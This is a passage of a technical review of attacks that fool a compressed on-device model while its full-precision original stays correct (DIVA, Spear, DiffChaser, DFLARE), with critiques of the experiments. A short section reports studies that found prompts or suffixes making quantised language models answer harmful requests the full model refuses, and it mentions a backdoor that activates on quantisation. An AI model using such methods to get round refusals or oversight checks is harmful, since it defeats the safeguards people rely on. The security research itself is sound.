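The softmax function may explain part of this tolerance. A model's probability for the correct class changes with that class's logit at a rate of $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is tiny when the probability is close to 0 or 1. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher recognises a photograph of a pineapple with 100.0% confidence and the student with 98.5%. The rate is then at most about 0.0005 for the teacher and about 0.015 for the student, so the first steps of DIVA are close to an ordinary attack on the student. If the teacher's confidence drops to 80%, its rate rises to 0.16, and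 the attack starts to work against any further drop. Once the student's probability for "pineapple" is near zero, its rate is tiny too, and most of the remaining gradient goes towards keeping the teacher's probability high. After the attack, the student classified the pineapple as a cairn, a man-made pile of stones, with 79.2% confidence, while the teacher still recognised a pineapple with 76.1% confidence.

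DIVA also changes the teacher's internal activations. Hao and colleagues took 1,000 handwritten zeros that DIVA had altered so that a quantised ResNet50 would read them as twos, and plotted the activations in the layer before the output. In both networks, the activations for the altered zeros had moved towards those for twos, but they moved less in the teacher, where most stayed on the correct side.

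### How the experiment chose its images

The main tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hao and colleagues downloaded public versions of the three networks, fine-tuned them on 20,000 images and quantised them to 8-bit integers, with two epochs of quantisation-aware training. Quantisation reduced each network's accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. ResNet50, for example, fell from 72.1% to 70.1%.

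DIVA and PGD both had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps of 1/255. Both started from the unaltered image because a random start had been less effective in a single run. Unlike the gradient of the KL divergence, DIVA's gradient can be nonzero where the two models agree exactly, if they respond differently to a change in the image.

The attacks ran on 3,000 images, about three per class, that all the relevant models had classified correctly. The quantised MobileNet was right on only 67.4% of images, so at most about two-thirds of ImageNet could qualify. A joint success rate of 95% is therefore a share of the images that every model got right, not of all images.

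This selection favours easy images, since several different networks had to recognise each one. Easy images probably make the student harder to fool, but they also make it easier to keep the teacher's prediction correct, so it is unclear whether the selection raises or lowers DIVA's success rate. The selection also affects PGD, which was tested on the same images.

### Results on quantised students

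DIVA's joint success rate was between 92.3% and 97% on the three quantised networks, while PGD's was between 30.2% and 50.9%. PGD fooled the students slightly more often, but many of its images also fooled the teachers. The next table counts every image on which the student failed, whether or not the teacher failed too.

| Student | PGD | DIVA, $c = 1$ | DIVA, $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
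| MobileNet | 98.7% | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.4% | 96.7% | 97.7% |

At the default weight, sparing the teacher lowers the success rate against the student by 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points, and a larger weight recovers some of that loss. On ResNet50, PGD's joint success rate levelled off at 40.8% after seven steps. Since PGD fooled the student on 98.7% of images, it must have fooled both models on about 58%. DIVA reached a joint success rate of 96.9% by the eleventh step, almost equal to its success rate against the student alone, so it hardly ever fooled the teacher as well.

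A stricter test requires the student's wrong answer to be outside the teacher's five most probable classes. DIVA passed it 2.6 to 4.2 times as often as PGD. On unaltered images, the teacher's and student's probabilities for the correct class differed by 7.9 percentage points on average. PGD widened this gap to between 18.6 and 25 points, and DIVA widened it to between 56.6 and 72.4 points.

Hao and colleagues also tested two other standard attacks, PGD with momentum and Carlini–Wagner, which had average joint success rates of 39.4% and 25.5%, compared with 40.6% for plain PGD. None of the three uses the teacher, so the comparison shows that using the teacher helps, but not how much of the gain comes from DIVA's particular loss. An attacker with both models could also run PGD on the student, check the teacher after each step and stop at the first image that fools only the student. This simpler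 attack should beat plain PGD and would be a stronger baseline.

DIVA's lead over PGD may also depend on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each successful example changed the average output of four other networks, trained in the same way from different random seeds. With a budget of 1/255, 64% of the examples changed that output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. With a budget of 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect. Small perturbations thus tended to exploit weaknesses of one network, while larger ones exploited features that all the networks used. Hao and colleagues tested only 8/255, where PGD is likely to transfer well. With a smaller budget, PGD might spare the teacher more often and DIVA's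 lead might shrink, although a quantised student has more in common with its teacher than two separately trained networks have with each other.

### Results on pruned students

Hao and colleagues also pruned the three networks to about a third of their original size, then quantised the pruned networks to make a second set of students. DIVA succeeded on at least 97.8% of images against both sets, even under the stricter five-class test.

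PGD did much better on the pruned students than on the quantised ones, and its joint success rate came close to DIVA's. Pruning had changed the networks more than quantisation had. Even without an attack, the pruned students disagreed with their teachers on 17.1% to 33.5% of images, compared with 6.3% to 8.1% for the quantised students. An attack that pushes an image across a pruned student's decision boundary is therefore less likely to push it across the teacher's too. DIVA still had an advantage under the five-class test in most settings, and it widened the confidence gap by 8.3 to 16 points more than PGD did.

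This fits the linear theory, in which a student that starts further from its teacher should keep more of the difference after retraining. It also means that the teacher's probabilities help an attack most when the student is a close copy, because an ordinary attack is then most likely to fool both models. Students that disagree with their teachers on up to a third of ordinary images are not close copies, and a company that compared the two models' answers would probably notice the disagreement before shipping the student.

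### When the attacker lacks the original

The results so far assume that the attacker has the weights of both models. This assumption is more realistic for the student. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) points out that companies install identical models on many devices, so an attacker who breaks into one device learns the model on all the others. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI models in phones, describes several tools that extract models from apps or from a phone's memory, though custom encryption can make this difficult.

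For an attacker who has only the student, Hao and colleagues reverse the usual direction of distillation:

1. The attacker extracts the student's weights, along with its quantisation scales and zero points.
2. The attacker builds a full-precision network with the same architecture, starting from public ImageNet weights if they exist and from the student's own weights otherwise.
3. The attacker trains this network to reproduce the student's labels and soft predictions. In the experiment, this took 12,811 images from ImageNet's training set, none of them among the images that Hao and colleagues used to fine-tune and test the real models.
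4. The attacker runs DIVA with the rebuilt network in place of the missing original, and uses the resulting images against the real pair.

The joint success rate was between 71.1% and 96.2%, so an attacker could often predict how the hidden teacher would respond by using public weights and the student's answers.

The experiment made this reconstruction easier than it might be in practice. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned the real teachers from public Keras weights on 20,000 images, and the rebuilt teachers started from the same weights. Those weights were trained on ImageNet, so the real models had probably already learned from the attacker's 12,811 images. An attacker would have neither advantage against a company that trains its model from scratch on its own photographs. Many developers do start from public models, however. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) used public models from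 TensorFlow Hub to attack the fine-tuned versions inside Android apps. Hao and colleagues' result applies more clearly to such apps than to a company's private model.

An attacker who has neither model's weights has to build substitutes for both. The attacker first distils a full-precision model from the student's answers, then quantises and fine-tunes a copy of it, and runs DIVA on this pair.

| Attack | Weights available | Models rebuilt | Joint success |
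|---|---|---|---|
| DIVA | Both | None | 92.3–97% |
| DIVA | Student | Teacher | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA | Neither | Both | 30.3–77.2% |
| PGD | Student | None | 30.2–50.9% |

Even with substitutes for both models, DIVA had a higher joint success rate than PGD, which used the real student's weights. Under the five-class test, DIVA's rate fell to between 17.6% and 21%, below PGD's. MobileNet gave the smallest improvement over PGD, which Hao and colleagues attribute to small networks generalising less well. Other attacks on hidden models usually train only one substitute. DIVA needs the small difference between its two substitutes to match the difference between the real models, and an error in either substitute can hide that difference.

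### A face recogniser in device format

Most of these tests used a quantised model in the form engineers train on a server. To test a more realistic case, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a face-recognition network on photographs of 150 public figures, applied quantisation-aware training and converted the result to TensorFlow Lite, a format that runs on phones. The teacher was 99.4% accurate and the student 99.0%.

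TensorFlow Lite models produce predictions but not gradients, so the attack used gradients from the teacher and from the student before its conversion. Hao and colleagues altered 450 photographs that both models had recognised, then tested them on the converted model. They report a success rate of 98%. In one case the student identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the teacher still recognised Cage with 93.4% confidence.

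The five-class test gave lower rates than on ImageNet, probably because it covered only 150 people, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hao and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards a particular wrong answer. In a trial on ten people, they could steer the errors towards an average of only 8.3 of the 150 identities.

The converted model ran on a server with an ARM processor, the type used in phones, and received the altered images as data files rather than through a camera. The test shows that the attack still works after the model is converted to a device format, but not that it would work through a lens, in changing light or after an app's own image processing.

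### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. Companies usually apply it only to the large model, if at all, because it takes a lot of computation. Hao and colleagues quantised a public, adversarially trained ResNet50 and attacked the pair with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

With $c = 5$, DIVA's joint success rate was 12.8%, and PGD's was 10.5%. Hao and colleagues call $c = 1.5$ the best setting and report that its success was "10.1% higher" than PGD's. They probably mean percentage points, which would make the rate about 20.6%, because a relative increase would give only 11.6%, less than at $c = 5$. Either way, the rate is far below the 92% or more that DIVA achieved on ordinary quantised networks.

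Despite the low rate, the student was wrong on more than three-quarters of the attacked images, with a robust accuracy of only 22.63% under PGD and 21.77% under DIVA at $c = 5$. The teacher must have been wrong in most of these cases as well. Hao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together, because both learn to handle the worst case. This would help a company that relies on the teacher to detect attacks, since the teacher would now make the same errors as the student, but the device would still fail on most of the attacked images.

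This test covered only one network and one quantisation toolkit. It also leaves open whether training the student to match the teacher on attacked images would work better.

### Earlier and later versions of the idea

At least one attack before DIVA also fooled one model and spared another. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a "friend-safe" attack from 2019, which alters a photograph so that an "enemy" face recogniser fails and a "friend" recogniser still succeeds. The attack's loss adds one term for each model and a third for the size of the change. DIVA applied the idea to a model and its own compressed copy, which are much harder to separate than two unrelated systems.

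Hao and colleagues have published their code and data, but no one appears to have independently repeated their experiments on image classifiers. The closest later work is on language models. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model at two levels of numerical precision and searched for prompts that it would refuse at one level and answer at the other. Their objective, like DIVA's, has one term for each version of the model. Across four models, the average success rate was 84.0% when the two versions used different 16-bit floating-point formats, and 99.5% when one used a 16-bit format and the other used 8-bit integers.

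Those rates depend on a check for typical refusal phrases, which can mistake a cooperative opening for a harmful answer. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) searched for one piece of added text that would make a 4-bit copy of a model answer harmful requests while the full model refused them. On 426 requests not used in the search, a phrase check found a gap of 35.5 percentage points between the two versions. When a language model judged whether the answers fulfilled the requests, the gap was 13.6 points, up from 8.2 without the added text. Most of that increase came from the full model refusing more often. Their task was harder than that of Wang and colleagues because the same text had to work on every request, but the result gives no reason to expect DIVA's success rates on language models.

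Attacks that spare other models may also be fragile. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples with a loss much like DIVA's, which rewarded a chosen wrong answer from one network and the correct answer from the others. They then cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the images slightly at random. About 86% went back to the correct label. Only 4.5% of the examples from ordinary PGD did so, while 95.1% kept the attacker's chosen label. Crawford and colleagues used separately trained networks and a budget of 16/255, and did not test DIVA. If DIVA's images behave the same way, randomly changing each incoming image would be an easy defence, and an attack through a camera would be much harder.

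### Evidence from deployed systems

There appears to be no public report of anyone using DIVA or a similar attack against a deployed system. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists no attack that changes only the input and is designed to leave an original model's answer unchanged. It does describe a backdoor that is undetectable in a full-precision model and activates when the model is quantised, but an attacker has to plant it in the model first.

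Models in real apps are also vulnerable to other attacks. *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) attacked ten models from Android apps, and the later attack by Huang and Chen succeeded on 38 of 53 apps, according to the survey. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that one testing tool found potential weaknesses in 47% of the commercial apps it examined. These attacks only had to make the app's model fail. They support DIVA's assumption that an attacker can obtain and fool the student, but they don't show that the original model would still answer correctly.

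In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained a substitute for an 8-bit model designed for microcontrollers and ran PGD on the substitute. The altered images reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0%, and the full-precision version's from 84.8% to 40.2%. An attacker whose objective leaves out the original model should therefore expect to fool both versions.

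An attacker who has extracted a model from their own phone still needs a way to get altered images onto other people's phones. Huang and colleagues consider control over the input a strong assumption on phones, where the owner normally decides what to photograph or open.

DIVA also depends on the company checking suspicious images only on the original model, where they look normal. Running the student too would reveal a large difference in confidence between the two models, larger than the one PGD leaves. Hao and colleagues argue that this comparison takes a lot of work for a company with thousands of adapted versions, because engineers may not know which version failed. If the device's report includes its model version and the input, the company needs to run only that student.

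## The Spear attack, which uses full soft predictions

Spear, which Yu and colleagues published two years after DIVA, compares the two models' probabilities for every class, while DIVA's loss uses only their probabilities for the correct class. Spear also trains a neural network to produce the perturbations, whereas DIVA runs a new search for each image.

The Spear attack was designed as a better test of compressed models. Engineers often compute adversarial examples on the dense model, run the compressed model on them, and treat it as equally robust if it does about as well as the dense one. That test cannot find inputs that fool only the compressed model.

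### Two networks and five losses

Spear trains two networks while the weights of the teacher and student stay fixed. The *attacker network* takes an original image $x$ and produces an altered image $x'$ within the perturbation budget. The *detector network* takes both images and estimates how different they look, and its loss trains the attacker network to make smaller changes. This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

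Two losses measure how far the teacher and student disagree:

- The hard loss $H$ is the cross-entropy between their hard predictions, at temperature 1.
- The soft loss $D$ is the KL divergence between their soft predictions, at a temperature $t$ whose value Yu and colleagues do not give.

A hard label gives no gradient because it stays constant until the predicted class changes. The hard loss therefore presumably takes the teacher's top class as the label and measures the student's probability for it. If so, the hard loss on an attacked image is the same as the loss of an ordinary attack on the student whenever the teacher classifies that image correctly.

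Spear computes both losses on the original and the attacked image, and adds the detector network's loss $A$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1 H(x) + \frac{\alpha_2}{H(x')} + \beta_1 D(x) + \frac{\beta_2}{D(x')} + \gamma A$$

The attacker network minimises this sum. The soft loss on attacked images has the largest weight in both of the main experiments:

| Term | What it measures | Weight for classifiers | Weight for object detectors |
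|---|---|---|---|
| $H(x)$ | Hard disagreement, original image | 1 | 1 |
| $1/H(x')$ | Hard disagreement, attacked image | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $D(x)$ | Soft disagreement, original image | 2 | 3 |
| $1/D(x')$ | Soft disagreement, attacked image | 4 | 6 |
| $A$ | Visible change to the image | 1 | 1.5 |

The two terms for original images should have no effect on the attacker network's training. Both models are fixed and $x$ is an unaltered photograph, so $H(x)$ and $D(x)$ don't depend on the network's weights, and their gradients with respect to those weights are zero. This matters for the ablation, in which Yu and colleagues remove one term at a time.

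### Why the attacked-image terms are reciprocals

The attacker network should increase the disagreement on attacked images, but training minimises the total loss. Using the reciprocals of $H(x')$ and $D(x')$ makes the loss fall as disagreement grows, and a reciprocal cannot fall below zero. Putting a minus sign in front of each term would be simpler, but neither term has an upper limit, so a few images with extreme disagreement could lower the total indefinitely and outweigh everything else.

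The reciprocal also changes where the training effort goes. For any loss $L$,

$$\nabla\frac{1}{L} = -\frac{\nabla L}{L^2}$$

so minimising $1/L$ moves in the direction that raises $L$, with a weight of $1/L^2$. That weight is very large where the two models still agree and small where they already differ.

Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) faced a similar problem in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, where they trained a generator to produce images on which a teacher and student disagree, so that the student could learn from them. When they trained the generator by minimising $-L$, it tended to produce abnormal images with extremely different predictions, which made training unstable. They instead minimised $-\log(L+1)$, whose gradient also fades as the disagreement grows. The table gives the weight each version puts on $\nabla L$.

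| Disagreement $L$ | Minimise $-L$ | Minimise $-\log(L+1)$ | Minimise $1/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Taking the reciprocal of the KL divergence more than compensates for its vanishing gradient. In the earlier three-class example, shrinking the gap between the two predictions to a tenth of its size cut the factors on the student's logits from 0.20 to 0.02 and the divergence from 0.32 to 0.004. Dividing the factors by the square of the divergence gives about 1.9 and 1,240, so the image on which the models nearly agree now has more than 600 times the influence of the other image. The reciprocal is undefined when the predictions agree exactly, so a program would need to add a small constant to the divergence.

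Others avoided the vanishing gradient by changing the measure of disagreement. Fang and colleagues used the mean absolute difference between the outputs, much as Truong and colleagues later did with logits. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023) trained its generator with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of the two. This divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, so it needs no reciprocal to bound it.

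Some images may be impossible to separate within the budget, and with such a steep weighting they would dominate the training. How much this matters depends on whether the loss is averaged over a batch of images before taking the reciprocal, which Yu and colleagues don't specify. If it is, every image in the batch gets the same factor, and the reciprocal affects only the balance between the five terms and the size of each training step.

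### A trained generator instead of a search for each image

DIVA takes 20 steps for every image, and Hao and colleagues measured about one second per step on their server. Spear does most of its computation in advance, when it trains the attacker network. The trained network then alters each new image in a single forward pass, without needing either model.

Yu and colleagues give no running times, but an earlier attack with a similar design shows how much time this approach can save. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a generator and a discriminator against a single classifier. Excluding training time, the generator produced 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately.

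A generator must find one rule that works for all images, so a separate search can do better on any single image. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) proved that, under assumptions about the loss and the training, this shortfall depends on how closely the generator can approximate the best perturbation for each input and how far its training is from finished. They tested a single-pass generator on time series, using three datasets and three classifiers. It fooled the classifier more often than iterative FGSM in three of the nine cases. Its fooling rate was 18.5% against 11.3% in its largest win, and 45.6% against 88.7% in its largest loss.

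A search can also check the teacher's prediction at every step and stop at the right moment. Spear's attacker network produces one image without this check, but an attacker who still has both models could use that image as the starting point for PGD.

### Results on image classifiers

Yu and colleagues attacked two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger Swin Transformer V2. They compressed each in several ways:

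- a sparse version, trained with distillation, in a regular pattern that Nvidia's chips can speed up
- an 8-bit integer (INT8) version
- a version with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations
- an 8-bit floating-point version, trained from scratch

Only the sparse models here involve distillation, and they keep the teacher's architecture, so the results do not cover students with a different architecture. Yu and colleagues left out models from automated architecture search because they expected no general rule to hold across such varied designs.

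The paper compares Spear with FGSM, PGD and several other standard attacks. In its chart, the compressed models were about as accurate under Spear as under the other attacks, or less accurate. The dense models lost little accuracy under Spear but much more under the other attacks. This pattern, which DIVA also produced, is the main evidence that Spear spares the teacher. The paper does not report the joint success rate, which is how often the student failed on an image that the teacher still classified correctly.

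Individual examples show the intended effect. The dense model labelled a photograph of a fish and a fishing reel "tench", the species of fish, while the compressed model labelled it "reel". In a street scene, the dense version of Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects, correctly identified a pedestrian, while the compressed version labelled the pedestrian a snowboard.

### Results on object detectors

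An object detector draws boxes around the things in an image and names them. Its *average precision* (AP) measures, from 0 to 100, how well the boxes and names match the correct ones, so a lower AP means a stronger attack. Yu and colleagues compressed two detectors, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, and tested them on COCO, a standard set of images of everyday scenes.

| Compressed model | PGD, ε = 0.001 | Spear, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Spear, ε = 0.1 |
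|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, 90% sparse | 37.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| RetinaNet, 50% sparse | 37.9 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| RetinaNet, INT8 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| Mask R-CNN, 90% sparse | 41.3 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, 50% sparse | 42.0 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, INT8 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 35.6 | 33.1 |

Spear was stronger than PGD in every row, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. Different random seeds changed the AP by at most 0.15, so the lead is not due to chance. The lead was no smaller at a budget of 0.001 than at 0.1, which would fit Crawford and colleagues' finding that small perturbations tend to exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

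The smaller budget has little practical meaning, though. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Yu and colleagues do not state the scale of ε, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step, so saving the attacked image would round the perturbation away.

On the same scale, a budget of 0.1 is about 25 levels, three times what DIVA used, and both attacks look weak for that budget. PGD reduced the dense Mask R-CNN's AP only to 35.1. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), a 20-step attack with a budget of 8 levels cut an undefended detector's score on COCO from 39.8 to 2.8. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) also found scores near zero at that budget on another dataset. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022) described attacks on RetinaNet that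 did far more damage than PGD.

Yu and colleagues do not report how many steps their PGD took, or whether they computed it on the compressed model or on the dense one, as in the usual test they criticise. If they used the dense model, the table compares Spear with a transfer attack, and PGD aimed directly at the student might well have beaten Spear. The results support the claim that Spear damages compressed detectors somewhat more than this version of PGD, but not the claim that it is stronger than a well-tuned attack on the student alone.

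### Whether Spear protects the teacher's answer

The detection results include the dense models under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool but not under Spear, so readers can't tell whether the dense detectors kept working on Spear's images. If their AP fell as far as the students' did, Spear would be an ordinary attack that transfers.

The objective does not rule this out. Yu and colleagues' formal problem statement requires the dense model to have a low loss on the original image $x$, but not on the attacked image. The five-term loss compares the two models only with each other, so an image on which both models fail in different ways can score better than one that fools only the student, as with the KL divergence alone. Taking the reciprocal does not change that ranking.

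The gradient may nevertheless protect a confident teacher once the student misclassifies the input. Suppose the correct class is the first of three, the teacher's prediction is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the student's is (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). At temperature 1, the KL gradient has a factor of +0.35 on the teacher's logit for the correct class, so the attack now reinforces the teacher's answer. The factor was −0.225 in the earlier example, where both models still gave the correct class a probability of 0.70, and the attack worked against that answer. Which model fails may therefore depend on whose prediction changes first. This could explain why the dense classifiers lost so little accuracy.

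### Do soft predictions help more than hard ones?

The ablation is the most direct evidence on whether soft predictions make an attack of this kind stronger. Yu and colleagues trained Spear on ImageNet with each of the five terms left out in turn, and set all the remaining weights to 1. They then measured the accuracy of two compressed versions of ResNet-50. With a budget of 0.1, the results were:

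| Terms in the loss | Accuracy, 90% sparse | Accuracy, INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| No hard loss on original images | 22.5% | 22.1% |
| No soft loss on original images | 23.0% | 23.4% |
| No hard loss on attacked images | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| No soft loss on attacked images | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| No detector-network loss | 26.6% | 25.9% |

Both terms for attacked images matter. Removing either one raised the sparse model's accuracy by about 11 points and the INT8 model's by 5 or 6.

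Yu and colleagues also conclude that the soft losses contribute more than the hard ones, and suggest that soft predictions carry more knowledge about the whole dataset. For attacked images, the evidence for this conclusion is a difference of 0.4 percentage points for the sparse model and 1.0 for the INT8 model. If the test used ImageNet's full validation set of 50,000 images, 0.4 points is 200 images.

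The best argument for their conclusion is that the results are consistent. They repeated the test with budgets of 0.001 and 0.01, and in all six comparisons, removing the soft loss on attacked images weakened the attack more than removing the hard one, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. But the six comparisons may not be independent. If the same trained attacker network was used for all three budgets, they come from only two pairs of training runs, one for each student. Chance alone would make the soft loss look more important in both pairs one time in four.

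The ablation doesn't include the variation between random seeds, but the results for the original-image terms give a rough idea of it. Under the published formula, removing these terms should change nothing, but accuracy rose by 2.7 and 3.2 points on the sparse model and by 1.8 and 3.1 on the INT8 model. Repeated training runs may differ by two or three points, and the run with all five terms may have happened to be a good one for both students. In that case, a gap of 0.4 or even 1.0 points would mean very little. Alternatively, the program may use these terms in a way that the published formula omits, which would mean the ablation tested a different objective from the one in the paper.

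The weights also make the comparison harder. The soft loss had more than twice the hard loss's weight in the main experiments, but the same weight here. Even with equal weights, the two losses may not have equal influence, because they have different natural sizes and the unknown temperature changes the size of the soft loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack whose loss also added several terms without weights, and suggests that one term would dominate while the others hardly changed the result. In another case from that paper, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with another loss. This was mainly because the program used the raw gradient rather than its sign, and the cross-entropy gradient's very uneven size made the attack weaker. Spear's training also depends on gradient size, so a small advantage for one loss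 could come from its scale rather than from the information in soft predictions.

Using two losses can also make an attack stronger for reasons unrelated to soft labels. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched between losses during a single PGD run on one model. Adding a second loss to cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by a little over one point on average, and no single loss was best for every model. Some of Spear's gain from its soft loss may come from using two different losses.

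Removing the detector network weakened the attack, raising the students' accuracy by 6.8 and 5.5 points. This was unexpected because the detector's loss restricts the attacker network, so removing it should make the attack stronger. Xiao and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where their attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with a discriminator and 91.1% without one. A second network may make the generator easier to train, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

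The ablation measured only the compressed models. An attack that fooled both models on every image would score as well as one that fooled only the compressed model, so the results cannot show which loss terms help the attack avoid fooling the teacher. A better test would train one attack with only the hard loss and another with only the soft loss, tune the weight of each, repeat the training with several seeds and compare joint success rates. No one appears to have published such a test.

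### Later work

Spear appears to have no independent replications or direct successors. Yu and colleagues mention early results in which training on Spear's images made compressed models more robust, but they leave a full study for later.

Recent work on compressed models still uses ordinary attacks. *AERIAL* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings of brain activity, and compared one of them with pruned and quantised versions whose accuracy was within a percentage point of the original's. Direct PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of these versions to between 22% and 24%, close to the original's accuracy under attack. The models' results differed only when attacks computed on one model were run on another.

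## Finding disagreements without gradients

Engineers who test a compressed model before release and differential attackers both look for inputs on which the teacher and student disagree. DIVA and Spear both depend on gradients, but a model converted for a phone may return only its outputs. Software testers have therefore built search methods that need only the two models' predictions.

### Disagreement on ordinary inputs

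Some disagreements require no search. Before running any attack, Hao and colleagues counted the ImageNet photographs that one version of a network classified correctly and the other misclassified.

| Network | Original accuracy | 8-bit accuracy | Only original right | Only 8-bit copy right | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
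| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

The percentages imply a test set of about 30,000 photographs. ResNet50 lost only two points of accuracy because gains on 925 photographs offset most of the losses on 1,510. Someone who submitted unaltered photographs at random would fool the 8-bit copy and not the original about 5% of the time.

Pruning can do far more damage to particular classes. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small convolutional network that classifies each record of traffic from internet-connected devices as harmless or as one of 33 kinds of attack. Biswas trained the network five times from different random starts, removed the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer, and fine-tuned each pruned network for eight epochs.

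Average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result across classes, halved from 0.542 to 0.271. In 17 of the 34 classes, the share of records the detector labelled correctly dropped by at least ten percentage points in most of the five networks.

The cause was the first layer, which has only 192 weights in 64 filters. Pruning left 38 of these weights and disconnected about 29 filters from the input. When Biswas left this layer unpruned and pruned the others just as heavily, macro-F1 was 0.529.

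An attacker could exploit the damage from pruning with ordinary traffic. Biswas used some of the networks to find attack types that unpruned detectors usually recognised but pruned ones usually missed, then tested traffic of those types on the remaining networks. The pruned detectors mislabelled 72.4% of it, compared with 47.3% for the unpruned ones. The pruned detectors were no more likely to classify it as harmless, so the attacks still raised alerts, but often for the wrong type of attack. False alarms on harmless traffic also rose, from 28.6% to 56.3%.

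This attacker needs neither model's weights and sends no queries before the attack. But a company would probably notice a 16-point loss of accuracy, and even the unpruned detector made many errors. Students that nearly match their teachers are harder to test, because the existing test data may contain very few inputs on which the two disagree. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* reports that an 8-bit copy of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, disagreed with the original on only 5 of 10,000 test images.

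### Searching near the decision boundary

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought differential testing to neural networks. It uses gradient ascent to change an image so that several models' outputs differ and more of their neurons become active. This requires the models' weights.

The team that compressed a model usually has an unconverted version that gives gradients, as Hao and colleagues did for their face recogniser. But testing that version can miss errors that conversion introduces. In *DiffChaser*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) converted three small image classifiers to phone formats without quantising them, which should have left their behaviour unchanged. Their search still found disagreements with the originals for 4% to 18% of starting images with TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% with Apple's Core ML.

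DiffChaser assumes that two similar models have almost the same decision boundaries, so the images on which they disagree should lie close to both. It makes many noisy copies of an image and scores each by the gap between the two highest logits in one model. A small gap means that the copy is near that model's boundary between two classes. A genetic algorithm then mixes pixels from promising copies and randomly changes some pixels until the two models give a copy different labels.

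Xie and colleagues tested DiffChaser on networks whose weights they had partly or fully reduced from 32 to 16 bits. With two minutes per image, it found disagreements for 82% to 100% of the images, while DeepXplore, which uses gradients, never exceeded 21%. Access to gradients is therefore not enough if the objective is poorly suited to the task. DeepXplore's objective also rewards neuron activity, which has no obvious connection to small rounding errors. The test did not include a gradient attack aimed only at the difference between the models.

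### How DFLARE searches

DiffChaser's score comes from one model at a time. DFLARE, a later tool, compares the outputs of both. It starts from an image that the teacher and student label the same way, then repeats these steps:

1. It applies one random change to the best image found so far. The six available operations are changing random pixels, adding either of two kinds of noise, and blurring in one of three ways.
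2. It runs both models on the result and stops if their labels differ.
3. Otherwise it scores the new image and keeps it if the score is at least as high as the best so far.
4. It chooses the next operation, favouring those that have raised the score most often.

The score for an image $x$ is

$$H(x) = \frac{|p_{\mathrm{top}}(x) - q_{\mathrm{top}}(x)|}{\delta} + O(x), \qquad \delta = 0.001$$

where $p_{\mathrm{top}}$ and $q_{\mathrm{top}}$ are the teacher's and student's highest probabilities. $O(x)$ is 1 if the two full soft predictions are unlike any pair seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the best image so far has top probabilities of 0.900 and 0.880, so it scores 20 once its outputs no longer count as new. An image with a gap of 0.0195 scores only 19.5, but if its outputs are new it scores 20.5 and replaces the best one. DFLARE can thus accept a slightly smaller gap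 in order to explore.

To choose an operation, DFLARE ranks all six by how often they have raised the score. It proposes one at random and always accepts it if it ranks above the last one used. If it ranks $k$ places lower, DFLARE accepts it with probability $(5/6)^k$. This is still 58% for a drop of three places, so the preference for successful operations is weak.

### Results on 21 pairs of models

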